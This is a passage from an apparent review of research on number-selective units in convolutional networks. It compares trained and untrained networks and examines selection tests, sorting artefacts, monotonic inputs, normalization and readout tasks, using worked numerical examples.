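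Brandes and colleagues also trained a network to classify number. Only 19 of its units (0.05%) passed the selection test, yet it classified the number of familiar objects fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.64. The F1 score combines the share of a category's images that the network finds with the share of its answers that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 16 numbers would give about 0.06. Brandes and colleagues suggest that the network represents number in the joint activity of many units, few of which would pass the test alone.

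Both shares are below the 0.98% that pure noise would produce. As with Zhang and Wu's result of zero, this is probably because a large sample made small effects of display type detectable in nearly every unit.

### Peaks created by sorting

The pooled tuning curves also have a sampling problem, because sorting units by their highest response produces a peak even when the responses are noise. A small example shows how such a peak differs from real tuning.

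Suppose a researcher records many noise units and picks out four that happen to respond most to six dots. The last row of the table gives the average for four other units, which really are tuned to six:

| | 2 dots | 4 dots | 6 dots | 8 dots | 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unit 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Noise unit 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Noise unit 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Noise unit 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
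| Average of noise units | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of tuned units | 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 6 | 4 |

The noise units' curve peaks at one numerosity and is flat elsewhere. The tuned units also respond more to four and eight dots than to two and ten, and sorting cannot create that slope from noise. The noise peak stands out even more with 16 numerosities, because the highest of 16 random values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the other 15 average 0.12 below it. Rescaled from 0 to 1, such a curve would look like that of a perfectly selective unit.

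Sorting can still distort curves that contain a real signal, as the classifier's sloping curves do. A unit that responds almost equally to six, eight and ten dots will be assigned to whichever of the three gives the highest average in that sample. Averaging many such units adds a false peak to a broad curve, which makes the tuning look more precise than it is. A unit whose response only falls as the number of dots increases may also appear to prefer two, if its averages for one and two dots are close and noise reverses their order.

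Researchers can avoid this bias by sorting the units with one set of images and drawing their curves with another, much as Nieder and Merten split their neurons' trials in half. With 40 images per combination, for example, they could find each unit's preferred numerosity from 20 images and draw its curve from the other 20. If a unit's peak arose by chance, it would vanish in the second set. A tuned unit would still have a peak, and the sorting would no longer bias its height and width.

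Nasr and colleagues' data include a partial check of this kind. They compared the units' responses on trials that their small matching network got right and wrong. On incorrect trials, the average response to the preferred numerosity was still 91% of its level on correct trials. Those were different images, so a peak produced only by sorting should have disappeared. But this is an average over all the selective units, more than half of which preferred one or two dots, so it is little evidence about the few dozen that preferred 18 to 24.

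### Measuring the size of the effects

A reviewer of Zhang and Wu asked for effect sizes, which would avoid much of the difficulty with significance. The usual effect size for an analysis of variance is eta squared, the share of the total variation in a unit's responses that an effect accounts for. Estimates of eta squared are slightly too high in small samples, but otherwise adding images makes them more accurate without systematically raising or lowering them.

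With 80 images per combination, numerosity accounts for about 41% of the variation in unit A's responses, stimulus set for 0.3% and the interaction for 2%. For unit B, which follows total dot area, the figures are 29%, 27% and 14%. Both units fail the significance test at this sample size, but their effect sizes are clearly different. A researcher using effect sizes would still have to decide how much dependence on stimulus set to allow, and the number of units selected would depend on that limit.

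Zorzi and Testolin selected units by effect size in their model of the number sense. They regressed each unit's responses on number and total area, then looked for units with a large coefficient for number and a small one for area. In the trained model, 62 units qualified. This criterion suits units whose response steadily rises or falls with number. It would miss a unit that peaks in the middle of the range, because a straight line fitted to a symmetric peak has almost no slope. It also leaves out visual properties other than area.

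An equivalence test would address invariance more directly. The researcher sets a limit, such as 2% of the variation, and accepts a unit only if there is high confidence that its display effects lie below that limit. With this test, extra images would make a truly invariant unit more likely to pass.

The same reviewer noted that Zhang and Wu had not corrected for the large number of tests. Correcting only the numerosity condition would remove most of the 369 chance passes. Correcting all three conditions would partly offset this by letting through more units that depend on display type, because a stricter threshold makes effects of stimulus set and interaction harder to detect.

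The share of number-selective units can also fall while their tuning sharpens. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* reports that training AlexNet on ImageNet reduced the share of these units from 7.7% to 5.7% but raised their selectivity index, a measure of how sharply they are tuned, from 0.569 to 0.948.

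## Comparison with networks that were never trained

Researchers can test whether training produced a classifier's number-selective units by comparing it with an untrained network. Recordings from the trained classifier alone cannot show this. The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so if both are shown the same dots and given the same selection test, any difference in the results must come from the weights. If a result appears in both networks, training is not needed to explain it.

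The comparison also partly protects against faults in the test. With seven images per combination, the test lets through units that depend slightly on display type. This happens in both networks, though perhaps not equally often. Researchers who compare networks with brains use the same control for similar reasons. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* notes that a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as its training, and measures how much training adds to the resemblance between AlexNet and the human inferior temporal cortex.

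### Random weights and shuffled weights

The simplest untrained network has random starting weights, each drawn independently from a distribution that varies by study. Zhang and Wu used a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, and also tried a normal distribution. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* uses a standard method that draws weights from a normal distribution. This method usually gives the weights of a filter with m inputs a standard deviation of 1/√m, which keeps responses from growing or shrinking greatly from layer to layer. A filter in the last layer of Nasr and colleagues' network has 5 × 5 × 768 = 19,200 inputs, so its weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.007. Zhang and Wu's uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.058, eight times as large.

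This difference in scale should matter little for the selection test. Doubling every weight in a layer doubles the layer's output, and rectification and pooling preserve the doubling. Both variances in the F value become four times as large, so their ratio stays the same. This is exactly true only for a network without bias terms (constants added to each filter's output) or inhibition between maps.

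The other method shuffles the weights of a trained network, which keeps their values but removes the pattern that training gave them. For example, a filter of 3 by 3 weights in which every row is 1, 0, −1 detects a vertical edge. If the left column of pixels is bright (1) and the rest are dark (0), the filter gives 3. Shuffling the nine weights might put 1, 0 and −1 in the left column, and the same edge would then give 0.

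A shuffled network retains some effect of training because it keeps the distribution of the trained weights. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) describes an attempt to predict the responses of neurons in V2, an early visual area, from the units of a convolutional network. Predictions were worse with random weights than with trained ones. Scrambled trained weights gave slightly smaller errors than random weights, possibly because they came from the trained distribution. Comparing a trained network with its shuffled copy isolates the effect of how the weights are arranged, while comparing it with a randomly initialised network captures everything that training changed.

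### Number-selective units in an untrained AlexNet

*Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* by Kim, Jang, Baek, Song and Paik (2021) is the main study of number-selective units in untrained networks. Kim and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it displays of 1 to 30 dots, using three stimulus sets like those of Nasr and colleagues. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 maps of 13 by 13 positions, 8.52% of the units, or nearly 3,700, were number-selective. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021) summarises the study.

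In an earlier abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, the same group (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) instead shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and found that 9.58% of the units in the last layer were number-selective. This is close to the result for the untrained network, so the number-selective units there do not seem to depend much on the distribution of weights that training produces and shuffling preserves.

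The tuning of these units also resembled that of number neurons. In the shuffled network, tuning curves widened in proportion to the preferred numerosity, consistent with the Weber-Fechner law. KAIST Breakthroughs reports that tuning in the randomly initialised network also followed this law.

Both studies then tested whether the units' responses carried enough information to tell which of two displays had more dots. The researchers trained a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, to make this choice from the responses. Only the support vector machine learned to compare numbers, while the network's own weights stayed random. According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the method worked even when number conflicted with total area or dot size. A support vector machine that relied on total area would choose the wrong display when area and number conflicted.

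*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* compares untrained and ImageNet-trained versions of AlexNet on the same task, deciding which of two displays has more dots. With white dots on a black background, a linear readout from the last convolutional layer was correct in 84.5% of pairs without training and 85.4% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight combinations of dot and background colour, the trained network's advantage ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points, and the untrained network never fell below 79.5%. Training on photographs thus made little difference to this task. However, the task is fairly easy for a readout because it requires only some response that rises or falls with number, so success does not show that the readout needed units that respond most strongly to a particular number.

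### The case for random wiring

Kim and colleagues argue that random feedforward wiring, in which each layer sends signals only to the next, is enough to produce a basic number sense. Their untrained network had number-selective units that were tuned much like neurons, and a readout could use them to compare numbers. They also proposed that the tuning arises when random connections combine monotonic units from earlier layers. If random connections suffice in a network, they could also suffice in a developing brain, which would explain how newborn animals can judge number with little visual experience.

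The evidence supports the first part of this argument well. A network with random weights has learned nothing about objects, photographs or number, so any tuning it has must come from its architecture and the dot displays. Such tuning contradicts the view that number selectivity requires exposure to natural images.

Inferring from the network to the brain is less secure, because untrained AlexNet applies the same random filters at every position in the image. A filter that responds to a dot in one place will therefore respond to an identical dot almost anywhere else, which makes it much easier for later units to track the number of dots. Neurons in a developing brain have no known way to copy one set of random connections across the visual field. An untrained network with separate random weights at each position would be a closer model, and testing it would show how much of the effect depends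 on this copying.

Random networks also contain units that are selective for things other than number. Song, Baek and colleagues reported at the same 2020 meeting that an AlexNet with shuffled weights has units that respond more strongly to faces than to 15 other classes of image. A readout from those units separated faces from other objects better than one from unselective units. When Song and colleagues reduced the variation among random weights to 52% of its level in the trained network, the number of face-selective units fell abruptly. If the average weight stays the same, reducing the variation makes the filters more alike, which could explain the drop; rescaling all the weights should not have this effect. The result fits Kim and colleagues' emphasis on variation among connections. The presence of face-selective units also suggests that the architecture does not specifically favour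 number. A large set of varied random filters will probably contain some that are selective for many visual properties.

### The shares with and without training

The table lists the share of units in the last convolutional layer that passed the selection test. Training means training on ImageNet, and a dash means the row covers only an untrained network.

| Source | Network | Numerosities | Untrained | Trained |
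|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | Nasr and colleagues' design, uniform random weights | 1–30 | 12.8% | 9.6% (original study) |
| Nasr and Nieder | Nasr and colleagues' design, before training | 0–4 | 16.91% | 10.47% |
| *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* | AlexNet, random weights | 1–30 | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | AlexNet, random weights | 1–30 | 8.52% | – |
| Jang and colleagues | AlexNet, shuffled trained weights | 1–30 | 9.58% | – |

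The rows differ in architecture and images, so the useful comparisons are within a row. The untrained network has the larger share in all three rows with both figures. The trained network's share is 25% lower in Zhang and Wu's comparison, 38% lower in Nasr and Nieder's, and 26% lower in the 2026 comparison.

It is less certain that training lowers the count. Because units in the same map share a filter, the effective sample size may be closer to the number of maps than to the number of units. In the worst case, where all the units in a map give the same result, the 2026 difference of two percentage points would be about 0.9 standard errors for a single pair of networks with 256 maps each. The same calculation gives 2.0 standard errors for Zhang and Wu's comparison and 3.7 for Nasr and Nieder's, whose network has 768 maps. Different random starting weights would add variation. Testing many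 untrained networks would settle the question. There is no sign in any of the three comparisons that training raises the count.

If at least as many units pass the test before training, the share that pass after training cannot be evidence for Nieder's view that the trained network's units had specialised in particular numbers. The shape of the tuning curves is not evidence for it either, because Zhang and Wu found that pooled curves from untrained networks also looked like those of monkey neurons, whether the random weights were drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution.

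Zhang and Wu found that some units in untrained networks passed a test for number selectivity, and Kim and colleagues found essentially the same thing. Zhang and Wu considered it absurd that an untrained network should have number-selective units, and took the result as proof that the test was faulty. Kim and colleagues instead took the units to be real and concluded that number selectivity is innate to the architecture.

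There is no good reason to assume, as the argument from absurdity does, that random weights cannot produce a response to number. A random filter still responds to dots, and the units above it receive different input when there are more dots. About 1% of units would pass the test through noise alone, so a share of 12.8% means that number, or something that varied with it in all three stimulus sets, affected many units' responses. Zhang and Wu make a stronger case about how abstract the tuning is. The share of units that passed in the untrained network also fell rapidly as they added images, so the objection about sample size applies to both networks.

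### What training changes in single units

Training doesn't increase the number of selective units, but it makes their responses less variable. Nasr and Nieder compared this variability on a scale from 0 to 1. The average standard error was 0.35 in the untrained network and 0.043 in the trained one (p < 0.0001).

With an error of 0.35, the usual 95% interval around a point of height 0.5 on a tuning curve would run from −0.19 to 1.19, which is wider than the whole scale. With an error of 0.043, it would run from 0.42 to 0.58. The untrained curves have a similar average shape, but the average is a much poorer summary of the responses. This error does not separate variation between images from differences between units, so it does not show whether training made each unit's responses more consistent or made the units more alike.

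In the 2026 comparison, the average selectivity index rose from 0.569 to 0.948 after training, which suggests that tuning also became sharper. The share of units that passed the test fell from 7.7% to 5.7%, but losing the most weakly tuned units can explain only part of the rise. Even if every unit that dropped out had an index of zero, the lowest possible value if the index cannot be negative, the average for the remaining units would have risen only to 0.569 × 7.7 / 5.7, or 0.77. Either the surviving units became sharper, or training produced new units with sharper tuning.

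Training also changes which numerosities the units prefer. In Nasr and Nieder's untrained network, 32.6% of the selective units preferred the empty display, compared with 20% after training. Preferences in the untrained network were concentrated at the two ends of the range, and after training they were spread more evenly over the numbers in between. Nasr and Nieder interpreted the concentration at the ends as a bias towards monotonic units, which always appear to prefer the smallest or largest number tested, here zero or four.

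Converting the percentages into counts shows where the loss of units was greatest:

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selective units | 6,364 | 3,939 | −38% |
| Preferring zero | about 2,070 | about 790 | −62% |
| Preferring one to four | about 4,290 | about 3,150 | −27% |

More than half of the drop in selective units came from units that preferred zero. Units with a peak inside the range, which most resemble number neurons, might even have become more common. After training, about 50% of the selective units, or roughly 1,980, preferred one, two or three dots. The untrained network would have had fewer such units if more than about 36% of its selective units preferred four, which is possible given how strongly its preferences clustered at the ends of the range.

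### Whether training is irrelevant or refines the tuning

These results may mean that number selectivity does not depend on training. On this interpretation, the architecture produces the number-selective units, and training on objects only preserves some of them. The counts of these units are consistent with this interpretation, as are the tuning curves in untrained networks and the nearly equal accuracy of trained and untrained networks in comparing two displays.

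The other reading is that training refines number tuning that the architecture already produces. Random weights would give many units a rough dependence on number, and learning to recognise objects would make their responses more consistent and their peaks narrower. This explains the single-unit changes, which the first reading does not. The 2026 study also found larger differences in how whole populations of units represent number, which are hard to explain if training is irrelevant.

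The refinement reading is the better supported of the two, but training on photographs changes nearly everything about a network's responses, and the changes in the number-selective units may have little to do with number. For instance, if training makes units respond strongly to fewer images, their tuning could become sharper for almost any property. A useful control would be to measure selectivity for another property, such as the position or brightness of the dots, before and after training. If that selectivity sharpened just as much, the sharper number tuning would be a general effect of training.

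The word "refines" also implies that most units selective after training were already selective before it. Training might instead destroy most of the original tuning and create new tuning in other units, which could produce the same totals. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by testing one network before and after training, using Nasr and Nieder's percentages to calculate the overlap expected by chance. If selectivity before training had no bearing on selectivity afterwards, about 16.91% × 10.47% = 1.8% of the layer, or some 670 units, would be selective both times. A much larger overlap would show that training preserves the original units, while an overlap near 670 would favour replacement. Tracking the preferred numerosity of each unit that stayed selective would then show whether its peak had moved.

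The number of selective units in a network is a poor guide to how well it represents number. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network was correct on 95.6% of new displays like those it was trained on, and 68.4% of its units were number-selective. Brandes and colleagues' number-trained network had only 19 selective units. Another network, which they trained on both number and object names, had 71 but was only slightly better at classifying number (average F1 score of 0.591, compared with 0.572). Their object-trained network had the most selective units of the three, but a readout trained on its responses classified number poorly at every layer.

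## Which layers hold the units and what feeds them

Almost every published count of number-selective units comes from a network's last convolutional layer, so these counts do not show where the tuning begins. The tuning of a unit in that layer might arise from a combination of untuned inputs, or it might come from units in the layer below that are already tuned.

### The layers researchers have measured

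Nasr and colleagues found their 3,601 selective units in layer 13. They number convolutional and pooling layers in one sequence, in which layers 11, 12 and 13 are the last three convolutional layers. They write that tuned units far outnumbered monotonic ones in all the relevant layers, but they give a figure for tuned units only in layer 13. Zhang and Wu tested the same layer, as did Nasr and Nieder. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* covers twelve architectures, but it uses only the last convolutional layer, the fifth, for AlexNet and only the final features that feed the category layer for the others. Brandes and colleagues extracted responses from every layer, but they too published unit counts only for the last.

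In *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*, Yu, Su and colleagues examined every convolutional layer of AlexNet and of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with thirteen such layers. For each layer, they averaged how far the selective units' preferred numerosity moved when dots were connected instead of isolated. These averages imply that every layer had some selective units, but they don't show how many. None of these studies reports what share of the units in an ImageNet classifier's early or middle layers is number-selective.

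Readout results are available for more layers than unit counts are. Brandes and colleagues trained a separate readout on each of the eight convolutional layers of their networks to name one of 16 numbers. In the networks trained on number, accuracy rose with depth, mostly because the readouts improved on small numbers. In the network trained only to name objects, number accuracy rose much less, while a readout of object type improved steadily from layer to layer. An ImageNet classifier, trained on far more varied pictures, might behave differently.

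A signal related to number also reaches the output layer of a trained AlexNet. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports that the overall activity of the 1,000 category units rose with the number of blocks in mosaic pictures made of one to seven blocks, so this response had no preferred number.

### How much of the picture reaches a unit

Early layers have a handicap that any count would have to allow for. A unit in the first layer of Nasr and colleagues' network receives input from a patch 9 pixels wide, and the patch widens with each layer. A convolutional layer adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the width, where k is the width of its filters and j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in its input. That distance doubles at every pooling layer. After the first pooling layer, for example, the patch is 10 pixels wide and the distance is 2, so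 the 9-pixel filters of layer 3 widen the patch to 10 + 8 × 2 = 26 pixels. The filter sizes that Nasr and colleagues list give these widths:

| Convolutional layer | Filter width | Width of the patch, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 5 | 7 | 52 |
| 7 | 5 | 88 |
| 9 | 5 | 160 |
| 11 | 5 | 304 |
| 12 | 5 | 432 |
| 13 | 5 | 560 |

The picture is 224 pixels wide. In layer 11, the patch that feeds each unit is wider than that, but it covers the whole picture only for units at the nine central positions of the 49 in each map. In layer 12, units at all 49 positions receive input from the whole picture.

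For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the same calculation gives receptive fields 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels wide, in a picture 227 pixels wide. Even a unit in the last layer receives input from only about half of the picture's area, so AlexNet's number-selective units must be responding to a sample of the dots.

A patch of the picture can still carry a noisy number signal, because pictures with more dots usually have more dots in the patch. If four dots fall at random and the patch covers half of the picture, the patch contains two on average, with a standard deviation of one. With sixteen dots, it contains eight on average, with a standard deviation of two. This extra scatter between images makes the selection test harder to pass, so a low share of selective units in an early layer would be weak evidence that number is absent there.

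### A peak from rising and falling inputs

Kim and colleagues, who found number-selective units in an untrained AlexNet, traced the tuning back to monotonic units in earlier layers. Some of these respond more as dots are added and others respond less. A unit that adds up both kinds can respond most to a number in the middle:

| | 1 dot | 2 dots | 4 dots | 8 dots | 16 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
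| Rising input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falling input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum minus a threshold of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum peaks at four dots, although neither input does. Before a threshold is subtracted, the response to four dots is twice the response to one or sixteen. Subtracting the threshold sharpens the peak by reducing the responses to one and sixteen to zero. A network can easily implement such a threshold with rectification, because a unit with a negative constant added to its input stays at zero until the rest of the input exceeds the constant's magnitude. The inputs here change by one each time the number of dots doubles, so the peak is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, like the tuning curves of number neurons.

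The example works because each input levels off. If the rising input went 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the falling input 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, the sum would be 4 everywhere. Networks can make a response level off in several ways. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each block, so a second dot in the same block adds little.

The weights on the two inputs determine where the peak lies. Suppose the inputs bend more smoothly, with a rising response of 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 and a falling response of 6, 6, 5, 3, 0:

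| Weights | 1 dot | 2 dots | 4 dots | 8 dots | 16 dots | Preferred numerosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising 1, falling 3 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| Rising 1, falling 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Rising 3, falling 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 8 |

A layer with random weights will contain many mixtures of inputs that rise with number and inputs that fall with it, so its units will prefer many different numerosities. Kim and colleagues attribute the tuning to this random variation in the connections. On this account, units that prefer small numbers should give more weight to falling inputs, and units that prefer large numbers should give more weight to rising ones. When one kind of input dominates, the unit's preference moves to an end of the range. That fits Nasr and Nieder's untrained network, whose selective units clustered at the smallest and largest numbers tested.

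Two rising units can produce a peak without a falling input. If one responds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other starts later, with 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, then the first minus twice the second gives 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, which is the sharpened curve in the first table. Random weights are negative about half the time, so subtractions like this should be common. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* describes a related code in a convolutional network that learned exact number. Units in its last hidden layer were tuned to the transition between particular numbers, like the marks on a thermometer. Subtracting the response for one mark from the response for the mark below it would leave a peak at a single number.

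Every unit in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of units below it, including units whose responses peak at a particular number. Kim and colleagues add that the inputs to these peaked units rise or fall as number increases. The inputs could instead be peaked already, and deciding between the two in a trained classifier requires knowing which kinds of units the layer below contains.

### Monotonic units in the trained classifier

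Nasr and colleagues found few monotonic units in their trained network. These units made up 2.3% of layer 11, 0.9% of layer 12 and 0.5% of layer 13, or roughly 870, 340 and 190 units. When the team set the responses of all these units to zero and repeated the analysis, the share of tuned units, their preferred numerosities and their average tuning curves stayed essentially the same. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a network does not need monotonic units to develop number detectors. They added that researchers recording from people, monkeys and crows had also found only tuned cells, but this claim leaves out the graded parietal neurons of Roitman and colleagues.

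Much of this apparent contradiction with Kim and colleagues may come from the definition of a monotonic unit. A unit in the trained network counted as monotonic only if it passed the selection test, preferred either 1 or 30 items, and had a tuning curve that a straight line fitted with an r² above 0.5.

The first condition excludes most of the units we would expect to feed a tuned unit. A unit whose response rises with both number and dot size fails the test, so it counts as neither number-selective nor monotonic here, and the silencing experiment left it active. But it could still help produce a tuning peak, because a later unit could add several such inputs with weights that roughly cancel their dependence on dot size.

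The other two conditions would exclude the rising input from the worked example even if it ignored dot size completely. Its response levels off at four dots. If it stayed at that level up to 30, a straight line fitted across the experiment's 16 numerosities would have an r² of only 0.29. Its highest average could also fall at any number from 4 to 30, depending on the scatter, so the analysis would probably record it as tuned to some middle number. A response that kept rising with the logarithm of number would fit well enough, with an r² of 0.84. The falling input also fits, at 0.79, but it responds equally to one, two and four dots, so its preferred numerosity would come out as 1 only about a third of the time, by chance. The definition therefore tends to miss inputs whose response curves bend, which are the inputs the account depends on.

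The silencing was also small in scale. A unit in layer 13 has up to 19,200 inputs from layer 12, so silencing 0.9% of that layer removes about 170 of those inputs if monotonic units are spread evenly. Still, the result shows that the tuning doesn't depend on those few units.

Other researchers define number-sensitive units in ways that include those whose response rises or falls with number. In Zorzi and Testolin's model, 23 units met their regression criterion before learning and 62 met it afterwards. Most of the increase was in units whose response falls with number, and the share of these units almost tripled. In *The number sense is an emergent property*, DeWind calls units in an object classifier numerosity-selective if their activity varies with number but not with the size or spacing of the items, a description that fits a steadily rising unit as well as a peaked one.

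A population analysis also suggests that peaks are a minor part of the number signal. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* analyzes AlexNet's last-layer responses to displays that mixed black and white dots in different proportions. The responses were averaged for each number to find the directions along which these averages varied most. One direction was kept for number and two for the proportion of white dots, and together they captured more than 90% of the variation between conditions in most of the networks' training states. Units with peaks scattered across the range would need several directions for number. A single direction suggests that most of the variation follows one shared profile, inverted in some units. The simplest such profile is a steady rise. However, strongly responding units dominate this kind of analysis, so a minority of tuned units could exist without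 affecting the result much.

The two studies also used different networks. Monotonic inputs may matter in an untrained AlexNet but matter less once training has changed the filters. A fairer test would classify a unit as monotonic if its response rises with numerosity in all three stimulus sets, or falls in all three, even if its overall response level differs between sets. Silencing those units in layer 12, and separately silencing an equal number of randomly chosen units for comparison, would show whether the peaks in layer 13 depend on them.

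### Contrast and normalization as sources of number signals

Each filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels, so the rising units also need an explanation. Their most likely source is local contrast. Many early filters, in networks and in the visual system, subtract the brightness around a small patch from the brightness inside it. These centre-surround filters respond to edges and small spots but not to uniform areas. The sum of their responses over the whole picture grows roughly with the total length of the edges.

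In the displays of Nasr and colleagues, total edge length increases with number in both the standard set and the set with constant total area, but much faster in the standard set. A unit that adds up edges will therefore respond more as number increases in both sets, but it will also depend heavily on dot size, so the definition of Nasr and colleagues excludes it. In *The Representation Of Numerosity In The Human Brain And Machines*, Karami (2024) found that people's brains also represent number early, in visual areas as well as parietal and temporal ones, and before features such as size and spacing emerge. Karami also found that the way the hidden layers of a convolutional network represented number closely resembled that of the early visual areas, but was less similar to that of the later, associative areas.

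Divisive normalization is one candidate for removing the remaining dependence on dot size. It divides each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours plus a constant. Suppose one large dot produces a total response of 20 in the units around it, and a small dot produces 5. Before normalization, one large dot and four small ones both give 20. If the constant is 1 and the response around each dot is divided by its local total plus that constant, the large dot gives 20/21, or 0.95, and each small dot gives 5/6, or 0.83. The four small dots together give 3.3, so the summed response is now close to the number of dots.

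The division works only if the dots are far enough apart. Two small dots in the same neighbourhood give 10/11, or 0.91, instead of 1.67, so this kind of network should underestimate the number of dots in crowded displays.

Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, built a model from centre-surround filters and divisive normalization. It follows an older design by Dehaene and Changeux, in which filters of different widths cover every position. In the older design, the filter that best matches a dot's size suppresses all the others at that position, and a final layer sums the remaining activity. Park and Huber object that such strong suppression turns vision into a literal count of dots, which they consider implausible for early visual areas, so they use normalization as a weaker form of the same competition. Stoianov and Zorzi's model corrects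 for total area by subtraction, using inhibitory connections that its second layer developed from units encoding total area.

The network of Nasr and colleagues has a normalization step too, but it differs from the one in the example. For the unit in map i at a given position, the rule is

bᵢ = aᵢ / (2 + 0.0001 × Σ aⱼ²)^0.75

where aᵢ is the response before normalization, bᵢ is the response after it, and the sum runs over about 15 neighbouring maps at the same position. The rule never compares one position with another, so it cannot equalise a large dot and a small one in the way described above. It is also very weak. If all 15 neighbours have a response of 1, the division reduces a unit's response by only 0.06% compared with silent neighbours. If they all have a response of 10, the reduction is about 5%. Another step in the network rescales the filters' outputs to a standard deviation of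 1 before rectification, so responses far above 10 should be uncommon unless learned scaling restores them.

Nasr and colleagues did not report a run without normalization between neighbouring units, so its role in their network is untested. They say that their findings did not depend on the network's exact settings, but they list only the number of layers, the number of filters and the filter sizes. The VGG16 results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this normalization is dispensable, because the standard VGG16 lacks it and still contains number-selective units. Inhibition can help produce number tuning in other models. In *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense*, Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022) obtained number-selective units with distance and size effects from random weights combined with inhibition between neighbours. Their model was built around inhibition, so the result does not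 show whether a classifier relies on it.

Contrast explains number signals best for dots on a plain background, where almost every edge belongs to an item. In a photograph, textures and shadows add other edges. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) used photorealistic scenes with varied objects and backgrounds. Untrained networks did not distinguish between different numbers of objects and seemed to encode summary statistics of the scene, as expected if contrast were their only source of information about number. Networks trained to recognise objects carried information about number, spread across the activity of many units.

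## Reading number from the units and silencing them

Researchers have used two methods to test whether number-selective units help with judging number. They train a readout, a small classifier that learns to predict number from the units' responses while the rest of the network stays frozen. They also silence units by setting their responses to zero and see which judgments fail.

A successful readout shows only that the units' responses contain information about number. The classifier uses this information only if the object names it gives depend on it. For example, a readout from an untrained network can compare numbers well, even though the network performs no task and so cannot be using number for anything.

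### The matching task

Nasr and colleagues modelled their task on one that Nieder's laboratory gives to monkeys. In each trial, the network processed two displays, a sample and a test, and a readout classified them as having the same or different numbers of dots. The sample had 1 to 30 dots, and the test had 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many.

The readout received only the responses of the 3,601 number-selective units to each display. These responses fed 16 intermediate units, which fed two output units, one for "same" and one for "different". At each training step, the program silenced a random 75% of the inputs, a standard way to keep the readout from relying too heavily on a few of them. After training on 4,800 images, the readout was correct in 81% of trials with new images, compared with a stated chance level of 50%.

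That chance level assumes that half of the trials were matches. Nasr and colleagues describe the five ratios as randomly chosen. If all five were equally likely, only a fifth of trials would be matches, and a readout that always answered "different" would score 80%, which would make 81% much less impressive. The readout did not always answer "different", though, since it answered "same" most often when the numbers matched.

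The readout is also powerful for a network with only 16 intermediate units. It takes in 7,202 unit responses to two displays, so its first layer has about 115,000 weights, and training adjusted all of them to judge number. It can combine the responses in ways that the classifier never does.

The model's errors followed the distance and size effects. Nasr and colleagues plotted how often it answered "same" for each sample number and fitted a Gaussian to each curve. On a linear scale, the curves widened as the sample number grew (r = 0.92). On a logarithmic scale, their width showed no significant trend (r = −0.36, p = 0.17).

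The choice of test numbers may have contributed to the size effect. For a sample of 4 dots, the closest non-matching tests had about 3 or 5 dots, while for a sample of 20 they had 14 or 26. Training never required the readout to distinguish 20 from 21, so it favored a wider tolerance at larger numbers.

### Why human-like errors are weak evidence

Distance and size effects arise in almost any system that represents number on a logarithmic scale with some noise. Suppose a system represents n dots by a single value, x = ln n + e, where e is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. To decide which of two displays has more dots, it picks the one with the larger x. If n₂ is the larger number, the probability of a correct answer is

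P = Φ( ln(n₂/n₁) / (s√2) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below z. The √2 appears because both displays contribute noise. With s = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Numbers compared | Ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 1.25 | 74% |
| 4 and 8 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 16 and 17 | 1.06 | 57% |
| 16 and 20 | 1.25 | 74% |

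Comparing 4 with 5 is harder than comparing 4 with 8 (the distance effect) but easier than comparing 16 with 17 (the size effect). The system has no units that prefer particular numbers, and x could be the response of one monotonic unit.

Even the logarithm is unnecessary. If the system represents n itself, with noise whose standard deviation is a quarter of n, the four results become 73%, 96%, 57% and 73%. An experimenter would need very many trials to tell the two systems apart by their errors.

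Very different networks produce similar effects. In *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models*, monotonic units were enough to produce the errors typical of approximate number judgments in a network that learned without labels. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network learned its 16 numbers as unrelated labels, but its answers also became more scattered for larger numbers when it was tested on dots that varied more in size than those in its training images. The shortest range containing 85% of its answers covered a single number for displays of 1, 2 and 4, and widened from 6 onwards.

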